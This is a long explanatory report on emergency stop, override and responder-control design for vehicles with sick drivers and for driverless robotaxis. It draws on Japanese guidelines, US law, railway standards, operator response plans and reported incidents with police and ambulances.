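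The figure of 3.2 seconds comes from an earlier phase of the ministry's vehicle safety programme, which estimated how long drivers take to react to a warning. Manufacturers may vary the delay with the driving situation and may shorten it if drivers have practised cancelling. If several sources detect a problem at once, the vehicle follows whichever would start braking first. A driver who presses the button therefore ends the wait, even if a passenger has already pressed theirs.

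A coach at 100 km/h covers 89 m during the 3.2-second delay, possibly with nobody steering. Braking at 2.45 m/s², the guideline's maximum for large vehicles, it then needs about 157 m and 11 seconds to stop. Small passenger cars may brake at up to 4.00 m/s². The ministry took both limits from its rules for adaptive cruise control, partly to protect the traffic behind. A bus with standing passengers should brake more gently to keep them from falling.

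It also rejected braking in stages and giving a longer warning before braking. Braking in stages had no demonstrated benefit for following drivers, and simulator research suggested that it could let them close the gap. In another simulator study, a longer warning did not reduce the chance of a rear-end collision, and some following drivers slowed down and then accelerated again while the warning continued. Simulator results may not carry over fully to real roads, but they are a reason to keep the warning short and brake steadily.

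While the system is stopping the vehicle, it accepts the driver's braking if that is stronger than its own, but ignores the accelerator. Japanese accident investigators found cases in which a collapsing driver had apparently slumped onto the accelerator. The system may accept steering only if it can tell that the steering is deliberate, since a falling body can also turn the wheel. Regulation 157 ranks the three controls in much the same order, although it deals with a driver who may be awake and a system that can drive. Because these two separate sets of rules largely agree, the ranking is a sensible default for other designs.

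An emergency stop button must be easy for a suddenly ill driver to press. Tanaka, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) compared switch positions and shapes using an ergonomic analysis and a questionnaire in *A Study on Operation Method for Emergency Stop Switch While Driver's Sudden Illness*. They favoured a raised switch 26 to 30 mm across at the front of the centre console, which a driver could press with closed eyes while slumping to the right. A questionnaire cannot show what people will do during a real heart attack, so the result is more useful as a starting point for tests than as a specification.

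Sensors have the opposite weakness, because they can activate when nothing is wrong. UD Trucks' customer notice *EDSSについてのお知らせ* (2026) warns that strong sunlight, glasses, masks, hats and towels can cause detection errors by the camera, as can leaning forward or looking down. The truck may then sound warnings or brake even though the driver is fit to continue. Pressing a cancel switch ends the intervention. The notice does not give a false activation rate, but many of its examples are common in a lorry driver's working day.

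A healthy driver must be able to find the switch that ends the stop within seconds, and a rescuer who has never seen the vehicle must be able to recognise it. The guideline also requires that a sick driver or a passenger cannot easily release the vehicle. These requirements conflict, because a switch within easy reach of a healthy driver is also within reach of a confused one. Releasing the system may let the vehicle roll, so a rescuer should secure the vehicle first.

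The basic system also cannot choose where to stop. It may stop in a live lane, and the guideline acknowledges that this could break traffic law or fail to prevent a crash. The ministry issued further guidelines for versions that move to the roadside, for expressways in 2018 and for ordinary roads in 2019. Even the basic version is defensible, because a bus with an unconscious driver is more dangerous moving than stopped almost anywhere.

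### Drivers who should not be driving

The Japanese guideline is meant for sudden illness that the driver could not have foreseen. It does not exclude drunkenness or fatigue, because a system can hardly distinguish them from illness. In the United States, by contrast, Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 directs the Department of Transportation to require technology to prevent drunk and impaired driving in new passenger vehicles.

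The technology must "passively monitor" the driver's performance for signs of impairment, passively detect a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or do both. If it finds a problem, it must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". "Passively" rules out a device that drivers must blow into before starting the car.

Opponents call this a "kill switch". Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, the best known of them, has argued that a car should not be able to judge its driver and shut itself down. Others have warned that the government could use the technology to disable cars remotely. In November 2023 and January 2026, the House of Representatives rejected Massie's attempts to block funding for the mandate.

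The statute requires a system in the car that monitors the driver. It does not require a radio link, a remote command or police access, so its text does not support the claim about government control. A system without these features would act only on its own car, and no one could trigger it from outside.

But this reply answers only part of the objection. The section does not prohibit manufacturers from connecting the system to a network, set rules for the data the system collects, or specify who may release the car after a false detection. The system could prevent someone from driving away from a wildfire or a violent partner because their tiredness or panic resembles drunkenness. An override would help them, though drunk drivers would use it too. One compromise would be to let the car move slowly for a short distance while its occupant calls for help.

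The phrase "prevent or limit" also leaves open what should happen when a car is already moving. Refusing to start a parked car usually leaves its driver somewhere safe, but cutting the power on a motorway does not. If the technology detects impairment during a trip, the car must be able to warn the driver, let a sober driver cancel the intervention, brake gradually and stay stopped. The Japanese system already has these features, and American regulators could borrow from it.

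The law required a final rule by November 2024. NHTSA published an advance notice in January 2024, in which it asked questions without proposing a standard. It missed the deadline and had still not issued a final rule at the start of 2026. The law allows the department to extend the deadline by up to three years, to November 2027, and gives manufacturers two to three years to comply once a rule is issued. No car sold in late 2026 therefore has to carry the technology, and a rule issued on the last permitted day would apply from late 2029 at the earliest.

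### Stop buttons for passengers

If a passenger in a Japanese coach presses the emergency stop button as a prank, the driver has 3.2 seconds to cancel the stop. A robotaxi has no driver, so the button's design and the operator's staff have to filter out pranks instead.

Two American industry groups have published papers on the question. The earlier paper, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), recommends that every commercial robotaxi have an emergency stop that passengers can reach at any time. Its examples of emergencies include a fire in the cabin, a threat of violence from another passenger and a collapsed bridge. It presumes that any non-emergency use is misuse or abuse. That is reasonable for a control that can stop a car in traffic, but only if passengers have a gentler way to end a trip.

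When the car receives the command, it should first look for an immediately available stopping place outside the active lanes. If there is none, it should make a stop in path. This agrees with the response to cabin smoke in the table of emergencies above.

The paper suggests warning labels, careful placement and two-motion activation to discourage improper use. Two-motion activation requires the passenger to do two things in sequence, such as lifting a cover and pressing the button beneath it. An elbow or a dropped bag will rarely do both, but someone who intends harm easily can, so the measure makes accidental activation less likely and has little effect on abuse. Tanaka and colleagues favour the opposite design for a sick driver, who needs a large target and a single push.

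A control that needs two motions can exclude a passenger who can use only one hand or who cannot see the cover. The consortium recognises that some passengers may have difficulty activating the feature, but does not choose a solution. A long press might suit some of them better than a cover. A spoken command would suit others, though not a passenger who is trying not to alert an attacker. A designer can offer two ways to give the same command, provided that both need a deliberate act.

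The car should respond to the button at once, either by slowing down or by announcing that it is about to stop. Otherwise, a frightened passenger may press the button again, try to open a door or assume that the button is broken. Slowing gently is better because it also shortens the stop. Braking at 1 m/s² for two seconds slows the car from 30 mph to about 25.5 mph while it is still planning where to stop. An announcement should follow, since a passenger may not know whether the car has slowed because of the button or a traffic light.

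After a stop in path, the car could turn on its hazard lights, warn the passengers about passing traffic and stay where it is until someone, such as the fleet operator, authorises it to move. If the wait may be long, the car needs a way to stay still without power, such as a parking brake that remains locked.

The second group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, is part of an SAE industry programme. Its *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (2020), published a year later, recommends an emergency stop, an emergency call, or both, in every fleet-managed Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle. Edward Straub, the consortium's executive director, explained the difference in WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The stop commands the vehicle to come to a controlled halt, and the operator may then restart it. The call connects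 the passenger to the operator, who can then reroute the vehicle or have it pull over.

This recommendation is weaker than the 2019 one because a vehicle with only a call button would satisfy it. The difference matters when the operator is slow to answer. A car at 30 mph travels about 400 m in half a minute, and a passenger who smells smoke cannot stop it while waiting. However, a trained operator can refuse a dangerous request and can recognise a prank by talking to the passenger. A call is better when the passenger is unsure what to do, but a stop control is better when there is no time to wait for an answer. Cost and space are poor reasons to omit either control.

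Straub compares these features to the stop and call buttons in a lift, where riders can ask for help without controlling the machine. The comparison explains the passenger's role well, but it makes stopping seem safer than it is, because a stopped vehicle, unlike a stopped lift, can be hit from behind.

Companies have divided these functions differently. Waymo's help pages have described a "Pull over" button in its app and on the cabin screen, which makes the car look for a suitable place to end the ride, and a separate way to contact support staff. When Tesla began its service in Austin in 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat, and videos of the rides showed separate screen buttons for pulling over and for stopping in the lane. From Tesla's labels, the user can tell which kind of stop to expect. If a button were marked only "Stop", a passenger who expected an immediate halt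 might panic as the car kept driving towards the kerb.

A touchscreen is also a poor place for the only emergency control, because it may be dark after an electrical fault and a passenger has to look at it to use it. An app is worse, because the phone may be in a bag or in the hands of someone threatening its owner. Screens are good for ending an ordinary trip early, but a physical control is better for emergencies.

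### Whether a passenger may cancel

The 2019 paper leaves open whether passengers should be able to cancel an emergency stop they have started. Being able to cancel would help someone who pressed the button by mistake and spare other road users an unnecessary stop in a live lane. It would also help a passenger who realises the danger is outside the car, which should keep going.

The argument against letting passengers cancel an emergency stop is that the car cannot identify which passenger is pressing the button. If a woman presses it because another rider is attacking her, the attacker can cancel the stop. People may also play with the button if stops are easy to cancel, and a car that repeatedly brakes and accelerates will confuse the driver behind. The Japanese guideline avoids some of these problems by reserving the cancel switch for a healthy driver or a rescuer, but a robotaxi has neither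 on board.

A limited right to cancel would meet most of these concerns. The passenger could cancel the command during the first few seconds, while the car is slowing but still in its lane, and cancelling would automatically open a call to the operator. The attacker could still cancel, but the operator would then be on the call as a witness. Once the car has stopped, only the operator should be able to restart it, after speaking to the passengers and checking that nobody is getting out. This proposal has not been trialled, and the length of the cancellation period would need testing with real passengers.

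### Getting out, or driving on

Passengers often want the car to stop so that they can get out. In *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle*, Koopman (2022) lists reasons a passenger might have, including claustrophobia, fear of another passenger and a fire. Other reasons would be improper, such as wanting to block traffic or to get out on a bridge that has no pavement. He argues that designers cannot list or weigh every motive in advance. He concludes that some requests to leave a moving vehicle should be granted, although the vehicle should probably stop before it lets anyone out.

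Passengers may equally need the car to move. Koopman describes people under threat at a traffic light, as the woman in the taxi was, and people who want to drive through smoke to escape a burning town although the car's operational design domain excludes smoke. A passenger may also suspect that the officer stopping the car is an impostor. A human driver can choose to take these risks and answer for the result, but a robotaxi may have no one on board who is fit to make that choice.

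Passengers' age and sobriety make it harder to decide which controls they should have. Koopman thinks an eight-year-old should probably not be able to leave a school vehicle in the middle of a highway to avoid school, but a 14-year-old might reasonably demand a stop before the car enters floodwater. Requiring a sober, licensed adult on every trip would solve this problem but remove much of the benefit of automated vehicles for people who cannot drive or have been drinking.

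The usual answer is to let remote staff decide. Koopman objects that they are expensive, that it is hard to increase their numbers in step with the fleet, and that passengers may have to wait when time is short. A wildfire or an earthquake would produce many urgent calls at once, just when the emergency services were busiest. He gives no figures for waiting times, and an operator could publish data that proved him wrong. But a short average wait would not answer the objection about simultaneous calls, because a call centre that answers in five seconds on a normal day can still fail during a disaster.

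The car should handle requests differently depending on the harm a wrong decision could cause. Once the car has stopped, a passenger who cannot open the door during a fire may die, while one who opens it unwisely can at least look for traffic first. The door should therefore have a mechanical release that works without power or permission when the car is stationary, and a loud warning if a vehicle is approaching. Young children are a harder case, and an operator that carries them alone could keep to slower streets and have staff watch the trip, but it should not rely on a lock that nobody in the cabin can open.

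A request to drive on should have less authority than a request to stop. The car can leave a threatening scene when its path is clear, but a passenger should not be able to make it push through people, since the passenger may be mistaken about the danger or may be causing it. Driving outside the operational design domain requires even more caution. If remote staff cannot be reached and staying would clearly be fatal, a slow attempt to escape may be less dangerous, but the designers would have to test that mode in advance.

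### What railways have learned

Railways have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. A passenger may have a good reason to stop a train but not know that it is in a tunnel. The American Public Transportation Association's *Passenger Brake Alarm and Crew Emergency Brake Device* (2024), a standard for new passenger trains, gives the same handle different effects at different points in the journey.

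Pulling the handle applies the emergency brake while any part of the train is at a platform or the train is leaving it. At that point, a door may have trapped someone's arm or coat, and passengers can see a danger that the engineer (the train's driver) cannot. The braking is irretrievable, meaning the engineer cannot release it partway through the stop.

After the train has cleared the platform, pulling the handle sends a request to the engineer, who must acknowledge it within a set time to keep full control. If the engineer does nothing, the train automatically applies its full service brake. This braking is strong, but the engineer can release it by acknowledging the alarm and then commanding a level of braking that the railway has specified. Each railway sets the time limit with the approval of the Federal Railroad Administration, and the standard gives no figure in seconds.

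The engineer has this power because some places are worse than others for a stop. The standard's examples include tunnels, bridges, high embankments and deep cuttings, and conditions such as fire, smoke and floods. Stopping a train in a tunnel with a burning carriage may trap everyone on board, who could get out if it continued to the next station. Railways must decide in advance which locations and conditions justify driving on, write them into their operating rules and train their engineers to follow them.

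Other details of the alarm would suit a robotaxi too. An indicator beside the handle confirms that the request has gone through, and the crew can see which carriage it came from. An event recorder logs the request and any override. A crew member must go to the handle to reset the alarm, and will normally see there why somebody pulled it.

Passenger alarms are an old idea, but this version is less proven than it may appear. The standard dates from 2024 and covers new equipment, and American railways need a waiver to use it because federal rules otherwise require a brake that acts directly when a passenger operates it. The standard contains no data on how often passengers raise false alarms or how well engineers judge them. Engineers also know the line and are already on the train, whereas a remote worker responsible for many robotaxis may first have to find out which street the car is in.

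The most useful feature for road vehicles is that the train brakes if the engineer doesn't respond, so it stops even if the engineer has collapsed. A robotaxi with a call button could follow the same rule. If no worker answered within ten seconds, it would announce that it was about to pull over and then do so unless the passenger told it to keep going. At 30 mph, it would travel about 134 m during the wait. The passenger needs to be able to refuse the stop because a person who calls for help, unlike someone who pulls an alarm handle, may be trying to get away from a threat outside.

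The distinction between the platform and the open line also applies to cars. If a car is pulling away with a door open or a strap caught in it, it should stop immediately when someone inside presses the button, because it is moving slowly and the person outside may be close to a wheel. At higher speed, the same button can start a search for a safer place to stop.

The table applies these arguments to the cabin of a robotaxi. The times are proposals for testing, and they assume a city street.

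| Control | How the passenger uses it | What the car does | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for help | One press | Keeps driving; pulls over if nobody answers in 10 seconds | The passenger may tell the car to keep going |
| Pull over | One press on the screen or in the app | Looks for a legal, safe place to stop | The passenger may cancel or resume the trip |
| Emergency stop | Two motions on a physical control, or an equally deliberate alternative | Slows at once, then stops at the nearest safe place within a few seconds or in its path | The passenger may cancel in the first seconds, which opens a call; afterwards only the operator may restart the car |
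| Door release | A mechanical handle, once the car is stationary | Warns of approaching traffic and stays still | The operator checks the doors and the surroundings before the car moves |
| Drive on | One press or a spoken request | Leaves only if its path is clear, and opens a call | The passenger or the operator may change it to a stop |

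## Police signals and manual override at the roadside

A passenger who presses a stop button needs no further proof of authority, because they are in the cabin. A police officer gives commands from outside, with lights, a siren or a raised hand, so the car has to detect the signal, work out which vehicle it is for and judge whether the sender is really an officer. Once the car has stopped, the officer needs to know that it will stay still, and may have to move it.

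### A traffic stop, step by step

The survey of 378 responders comes from the COPS Office's white paper *Public Safety Considerations for Automated Driving System (ADS) Deployment*. After the survey and focus groups, the researchers held 17 online sessions with specialists in areas such as crash response and police training. The COPS Office gives no percentages in its summary of the findings. An earlier study, *In Pursuit of Emergency Procedures for Automated Driving System-Involved Scenarios*, questioned 79 officials from 22 US states and three Canadian provinces about six situations, including traffic stops.

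The white paper distinguishes indirect interactions (lights, sirens, hand signals), direct ones (opening a door) and informational ones (checking the registration). A traffic stop involves all three kinds, beginning with the lights and siren.

The car first has to detect the police vehicle. According to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), the company's cars identify emergency vehicles by their appearance and by features such as sirens and flashing lights.

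The car must then determine whether the signal is meant for it. Flashing lights behind it may belong to a patrol car making a traffic stop or to an ambulance trying to pass. In either case, the car should usually slow down and pull to the side. An ambulance will then drive past, while a patrol car will pull in behind. A designer can therefore postpone the decision until the car is at the kerb, where a mistake does less harm. If the car mistakes an ambulance for a patrol car, it will stay there until somebody releases it. The opposite mistake is worse, because the car may drive off as the officer reaches the window.

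The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide to the Tesla Cybercab Was Released* quotes Tesla's plan for stopping the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi. The car parks at the first safe location available and tries not to block private driveways. On a highway, it moves to the rightmost lane and "might take some time" to find somewhere to stop.

Suppose an automated car needs two seconds to recognise a patrol car and another five to confirm that it is staying behind. At 30 mph, with a gap at the kerb 150 m further on, the stop takes 20 seconds and about 240 m. At 65 mph, with the nearest usable shoulder 800 m further on, it takes 38 seconds and about 1 km. An officer could easily mistake that for an attempt to flee. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Texas First Responder Guide for Interactions with Automated Vehicles (AVs)* (2025) includes the pursuit of a driverless vehicle among its 19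 scenarios. Waymo's own guide mentions hazard lights only for a car that has already stopped or pulled over. Switching them on earlier, as soon as the automated car recognises the patrol car, would show the officer that it has detected the patrol car.

Once the car is stationary, the officer needs someone to talk to. Waymo's remote staff can speak through the car, lower its windows and unlock its doors. A passenger is a poor substitute for remote staff, and Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) tells responders to assume that anyone on board is just a rider. Waymo keeps the car's documents on the front sun visors, but Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* places them in the Model Y's glovebox and has officers contact support to get them.

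The officer must also be sure that the car will not drive off. A Waymo car will not drive itself while an airbag is deployed, a door is open, the car is in Park or the parking brake is on. But nobody at the car can select Park or apply the parking brake by hand while the autonomous mode is active, so a responder who wants to hold the car without calling the company has to open a door. If the doors are locked and there is no time to telephone, the guide advises breaking a window. It also recommends wheel chocks, because a car can roll regardless of what its software is doing.

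Kodiak, which runs driverless trucks, offers a clearer signal. Flashing amber beacons mean the truck is immobilised and cannot start driving itself again until the company's command centre authorises it. An officer can see the beacons from a distance, but has to walk up to the driver's side of a Waymo car and look at the display to confirm that it is in Park. Other operators should copy the beacon, provided it reflects an actual lock on the vehicle and not just the software's current plan.

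Kodiak asks the officer to tell the command centre when the stop is over, and the centre then explains how to release the truck. Waymo's staff can confirm with the officer that the car may continue. Operators should make that confirmation compulsory, because an officer who walks away may only be fetching something. San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car in 2022 for driving at night without headlights. Tandon and colleagues recount that it moved forward briefly after the officer walked away, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. The officer had no way of knowing whether the car was leaving or moving to a better spot.

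All these procedures differ between companies. In February 2026, the Texas Department of Public Safety's page *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 responder plans from 16 companies. Commercial operators in Texas must now file one, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). Training helps, and Waymo says it has taught more than 35,000 responders in person at over 150 agencies. Police1 reports that Waymo has also launched a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association. But an officer who has learned to open the door of one company's car may next encounter another company's truck, where they need to look for an amber light.

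### How well cars recognise officers

Even a good procedure does not work if the car fails to detect the officer. In a 2026 letter to operators, quoted by InsideEVs, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said the agency had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other responders. The agency wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases".

Police had complained for some time that driverless cars respond poorly to officers directing traffic. At a meeting reported by the Police Executive Research Forum, an American police research organisation, one official said Cruise cars kept approaching motorcycle officers who were directing traffic, until the officers feared for their safety. A deputy chief in San Francisco said driverless cars had "tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control", for example when officers escort a motorcade. Cruise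 has since stopped running robotaxis, so its record is a poor guide to the cars now on the road.

None of these accounts gives a failure rate, because nobody counted the times when a car obeyed. The companies could supply that count, but there are few public figures on how often cars recognise police signals in real traffic. Waymo's guide describes what the cars should do, but not how often they do it. Waymo's (2024) announcement of an independent confirmation of its first responder programme describes the programme's guides, procedures and training, which can be excellent even if the cars sometimes miss an officer's hand signal.

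Laboratory accuracy figures alone would not fill the gap. In a typical gesture test, software sorts short video clips into a fixed set of signals, such as "stop" or "turn left". In traffic, the software must first find the officer, who may be half hidden behind a van or waving a torch in the rain. It must then work out which driver the officer is signalling to. Accuracy on clips of "stop", even if perfect, does not measure whether a car would obey a signal meant for the next lane.

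Detection rates for sirens and lights would be more useful if they included the distance at which the car recognises them, since a car that detects every ambulance, but only from 20 m away, still gets in the way. The results also need to include false alarms, because a car that stops for anyone who raises an arm would respond to every officer's stop signal but would also stop unnecessarily. Tandon and colleagues point out that rare situations are poorly represented in the data used to develop these systems, so an average over ordinary driving would hide how the car performs in the rare cases that matter here.

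### Instructions from "road safety agents"

The UN rules require the ADS to have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from road safety agents such as police officers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a British proposal of April 2026 for the draft guidance. The proposal covers instructions to avoid a particular road and not to overtake, as well as the orders to stop, pull over and clear the way mentioned earlier. An agent may give them by lights, siren, audio message, written sign or a message on a police car's light bar. The summary does not mention hand signals, but officers on foot at junctions rely mostly on them, so manufacturers would be unwise to treat the omission as permission to ignore them.

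Under the proposal, if the feature has a fallback user, the system may hand control to that person. A manufacturer may also rely on remote intervention or let the agent drive the vehicle. The software therefore does not have to understand every instruction itself.

This is sensible for complicated instructions, which a remote worker may interpret better than the software. California takes a similar approach to heavy trucks with no driver present. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' new rules, *Order to Adopt*, require remote staff to follow directions from responders and traffic controllers when conditions on a truck's route make a detour necessary.

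An officer who steps into the road cannot wait the ten seconds or more that a fallback user may have under Regulation 157, and GlobalAutoRegs' summary mentions no deadline for any of the permitted answers. The software therefore has to make the first stop itself. Human help is suitable for later instructions, such as a wave through a red light or a request to turn round.

Letting an officer drive the car makes more sense as a fallback for when the car and the remote staff have both failed. Some robotaxis have no steering wheel, and an officer who is parking a car can't direct traffic at the same time.

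The guidance is still a draft. The UN working party forwarded it in September for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Disabling or moving the car by hand

Opening a door keeps the car stopped, but a responder who needs to clear the lane has to move it. To move a Waymo car, the responder phones the hotline or presses one of the disengage buttons on the steering wheel, which prompts a call from Waymo staff. The staff may ask for proof of identity before authorising manual mode. The responder can check that manual mode is on by changing gear, and then drives the car normally.

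To move a Cybercab, a responder asks Tesla for control. Tesla's *Cybercab Rescue Sheet* says that the control is for moving the car "briefly" to a safer location and that the responder must be in uniform. SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab* quotes a passage of Tesla's plan that also requires the responder to be ready to show a badge to a camera on the pillar behind the door. A Tesla employee checks the badge and then grants access to the controls.

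Bot Auto's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, for a driverless truck, relies more on the controls in the cab. Its methods for leaving autonomous mode include pulling out the parking brake buttons and putting the gear in neutral, as well as calling the company. The physical steps can still work when the phone network is down, but anyone who gets into the cab can use them.

Cutting a car's power can make it harder to clear from the road. Waymo's guide shows firefighters how to cut the 12-volt supply, which makes sense before they work on a wreck. But the car needs that supply to shift out of Park or release the parking brake, so a responder who cuts it to stop the car from moving may then be unable to roll it away. Under the guide, responders who cannot reach Waymo in an emergency may clear the road by any appropriate means, even though this will probably damage the sensors.

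Since 1 July 2026, the California DMV has required manufacturers of Level 4 and 5 vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) to certify that a responder near the vehicle can reach remote staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device. The staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs. The rule joins these abilities with "or" and does not specify whether staff need all three. They should have all three, because each suits a different emergency.

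The rules do not require a vehicle to have a manual override. If it has one, the override must let police and firefighters immobilise or move the vehicle as an emergency requires, and the manufacturer must train them to use it and review the training regularly. Neither provision covers ambulance crews unless they belong to a fire department, so a paramedic may have to depend on the voice line or on a colleague from another service.

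### The ambulance in Austin

In 2026 a shooting in Austin, Texas, killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. A robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene and blocked an emergency medical vehicle on its way there. The robotaxi stayed in the way until first responders steered it out by hand, according to Tandon and colleagues, who cite a report by Axios.

The account omits how long this took, how the responders got control and whether the delay harmed a patient. It shows that a manual override can work under pressure, but someone at the scene of a mass shooting had to spend time dealing with an empty car.

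If remote staff take 30 seconds to answer and another 30 to check who is calling, and the responder then needs 30 seconds to get in and drive, the ambulance waits a minute and a half. These times are guesses, and a trained officer might be faster. A car that recognised the siren and moved aside by itself would save nearly all of that time. If it did not, the next quickest option would be a remote worker ordering the car to move, since nobody would have to get in.

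Remote workers already give orders of this kind. *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* (The Next Web) describes an empty Zoox robotaxi that entered a fire scene in Las Vegas on 20 June, braked hard and stopped. A remote employee then instructed it to reverse. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox recalled the software. A remote worker needs a clear view all round the car to give such an order safely, because firefighters may be crouching beside it or dragging a hose behind it.

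### What stops a thief

The responder in Austin wanted a robotaxi that whoever is in the driver's seat can control, and a thief would want the same. The best protection is to separate the ability to keep a car stationary from the ability to drive it. Anyone can keep a Waymo car stationary by opening a door, but driving it requires authorisation from staff. Someone with bad intentions can therefore strand the car but cannot easily steal it.

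Security then depends on how the staff check the caller. Knowing the hotline number does not prove that the caller is a responder, since Waymo prints it in a public guide and puts a code for it on the car's windows. Texas gives its sheet of operators' emergency numbers only to responders, which reduces nuisance calls, but a number that thousands of officers carry will not stay secret. A name and badge number are better evidence, though someone else may know them. A uniform and badge shown to a camera are harder to fake at short notice, but the employee checking them may never have seen a badge from that county.

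The operator can strengthen the check without making the responder do more. Its staff can see where the car is, so they could call the local emergency dispatcher, on a number they already have, and ask whether there is an incident on that street. An impostor would then have to fake the incident as well as the badge. The call might take a minute, which is acceptable if the car is parked illegally but too long if it is blocking an ambulance.

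In urgent cases, a designer can limit the control a responder gets instead of adding identity checks. A responder mode could cap the speed at 10 mph and the distance at 200 m, which the car would cover in about 45 seconds at that speed. This would be enough to clear a junction but of little use to a thief. The staff could lift the cap after confirming the caller's identity, for example if the car had to leave the path of a wildfire. No operator's guide cited here describes such a cap, although Tesla's word "briefly" suggests a similar idea.

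A physical key carried by fire crews would work without any network, like the keys firefighters use to take control of lifts. But if one key opens every car in the fleet, anyone who copies it can open them all too. Any such key should therefore unlock only the capped mode.

### Signals from people with no authority

People have long used false police lights to stop drivers. Police forces commonly advise drivers who doubt a patrol car to slow down, turn on their hazard lights, drive to a well-lit place and ring the emergency number. A robotaxi can do the same, and its operator can make the call. At 20 mph, the car covers about 540 m in the minute that the call might take. It should tell the passengers what it is doing, and keep the doors locked and the windows closed until the dispatcher replies. If the officer is real, this delay is acceptable unless somebody's life is at risk.

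Hand signals from strangers are much more common than police signals, and mostly well meant. A builder waves a lorry out of a gate, or a neighbour stops traffic to let ducks cross. The car loses little by obeying a signal to stop, but obeying a signal to go is riskier because the person waving may not have seen a cyclist. The car should treat a stranger's wave as information and proceed only where its own sensors confirm that the way is clear. It should never drive through a red light because a stranger waves it on.

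Nothing about a traffic cone proves who placed it. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco stranded driverless cars by placing cones on their bonnets. A car that ignored cones would not be stranded this way, but it might drive over a fire hose. In the Las Vegas case, responders put out cones only after the robotaxi had entered the smoke. A missing cone can therefore be more dangerous than a false one, which causes some delay and a visit from roadside staff. The car should treat a cone in the road as a closed lane, whoever put it there, and look for another way round. If a cone is on the car, the car should stay put and call for help.

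Some people stop an automated car by standing in front of it. In 2024 a woman in San Francisco filmed two men who blocked her Waymo and asked for her phone number while the car waited. Checking identity can't solve this problem, because the car must not hit anyone. A designer can only limit what the blocker gains. After a few seconds the car can open a line to the operator, who can speak through the outside speakers, call the police and look for a clear route behind or to the side. The doors should stay locked to people outside, but the passenger should still be able to open them with the mechanical release. The blocker can still delay the car, and it would be dangerous to prevent this, because the car must also stop for someone lying injured in the road.

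### How much proof to ask for

Signs such as a uniform, a marked car or a reflective jacket take the least time to check, because the car can assess them while it is already braking. They are also easy to imitate, since anyone can buy a reflective jacket.

Before obeying a signal to stop, the car can look for a second cue, such as a patrol car parked nearby, other traffic that is also stopping or the same gesture repeated towards this car. Suppose a robotaxi passes 1,000 people with an arm raised, to hail a taxi or greet a friend, for every officer who signals it to stop. If the car mistakes 1% of them for officers, it will stop for ten strangers for each real officer. If it also requires a second cue, and one seems to be present in only one in 20 of those cases, it will make one false stop for every two officers who signal it.

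But requiring a second cue also makes the car miss more officers. If the car detects each cue 95% of the time and the cues fail independently, requiring both raises the share of officers it misses from 5% to about 10%. On a foggy night the cues will probably fail together, and the second one then adds less protection.

The solution is to let the car stop on one cue and require the second only for what it does next. Obeying ten strangers matters little if the car only slows or pauses briefly, but much more if it stays for ten minutes or drives the wrong way up a closed street.

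The strongest check is a call to the operator, who may then call the dispatcher. This takes far too long for a moving car to wait, but once the car has stopped safely, the delay does not add to its braking distance. The times in the table are assumptions, except that half of the last one is California's 30-second limit on answering.

| Check | Time | Distance at 30 mph if the car does not slow | Enough for |
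|---|---|---|---|
| One visible sign of office | 1 s | 13 m | Slowing, stopping, pulling over |
| A second confirming cue | 3 s | 40 m | Staying stopped, turning back, passing a red light on an officer's wave |
| Operator confirms the sender | 60 s | 800 m | Opening doors on request, handing over the controls |

Danger can justify skipping an identity check. A firefighter who sees smoke in the cabin should not have to show a badge before opening the door, and can break the window if the door is locked.

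In the invented taxi case, the car should stop without proof that the person in the reflective jacket is an officer, because there is a person in the road. It should call the operator as soon as it begins to brake, since the check takes perhaps half a minute and an attacker may be nearby. Once stopped, the car looks for a second cue while the operator's worker checks the cameras. If the worker sees a cyclist on the ground beyond the junction, the car stays or turns back. If the worker sees nobody there and the man from the bar is coming up behind, the car should leave by any clear route that does not pass close to the person in front.

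## Reaching vehicles through their operator, one at a time or by zone

The worker who checks the cameras in the taxi case can also command the car. An operator has a data link to every vehicle in its fleet, so a fire captain or police dispatcher can ask the operator to stop a car, move it or keep it out of an area. The operator verifies the request and its system sends the command. Officers don't need equipment that controls cars, so there is no need to secure thousands of their phones and passwords, which would be hard to protect. The drawback is that responders depend on a company that may be slow, mistaken or impossible to reach.

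### One request, from the call to the wheels

Suppose an empty robotaxi has stopped in front of a hydrant and a fire captain wants it moved. The table shows the steps that follow her request. The 30 seconds for answering is the maximum California law allows, and the other times are assumptions.

| Step | Time | What can cause delay | What can expose a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain finds the number and calls | 10 s | No signal, or the wrong company | Nothing yet |
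| Worker answers | 30 s | Every worker is busy | Nothing yet |
| Captain gives her name and identifies the car | 15 s | Several identical cars in the street | Details that do not fit the car's location |
| Worker confirms the sender | 30 s | The dispatcher's line is busy | The dispatcher knows of no incident there |
| Worker checks the cameras | 15 s | Smoke or a dirty lens | No fire engine in view |
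| Operator's system sends the command | 2 s | A weak mobile link | The worker's account lacks permission for it |
| ADS checks its path and moves | 5 s | A hose across the path | Nothing, but it can still prevent an unsafe move |

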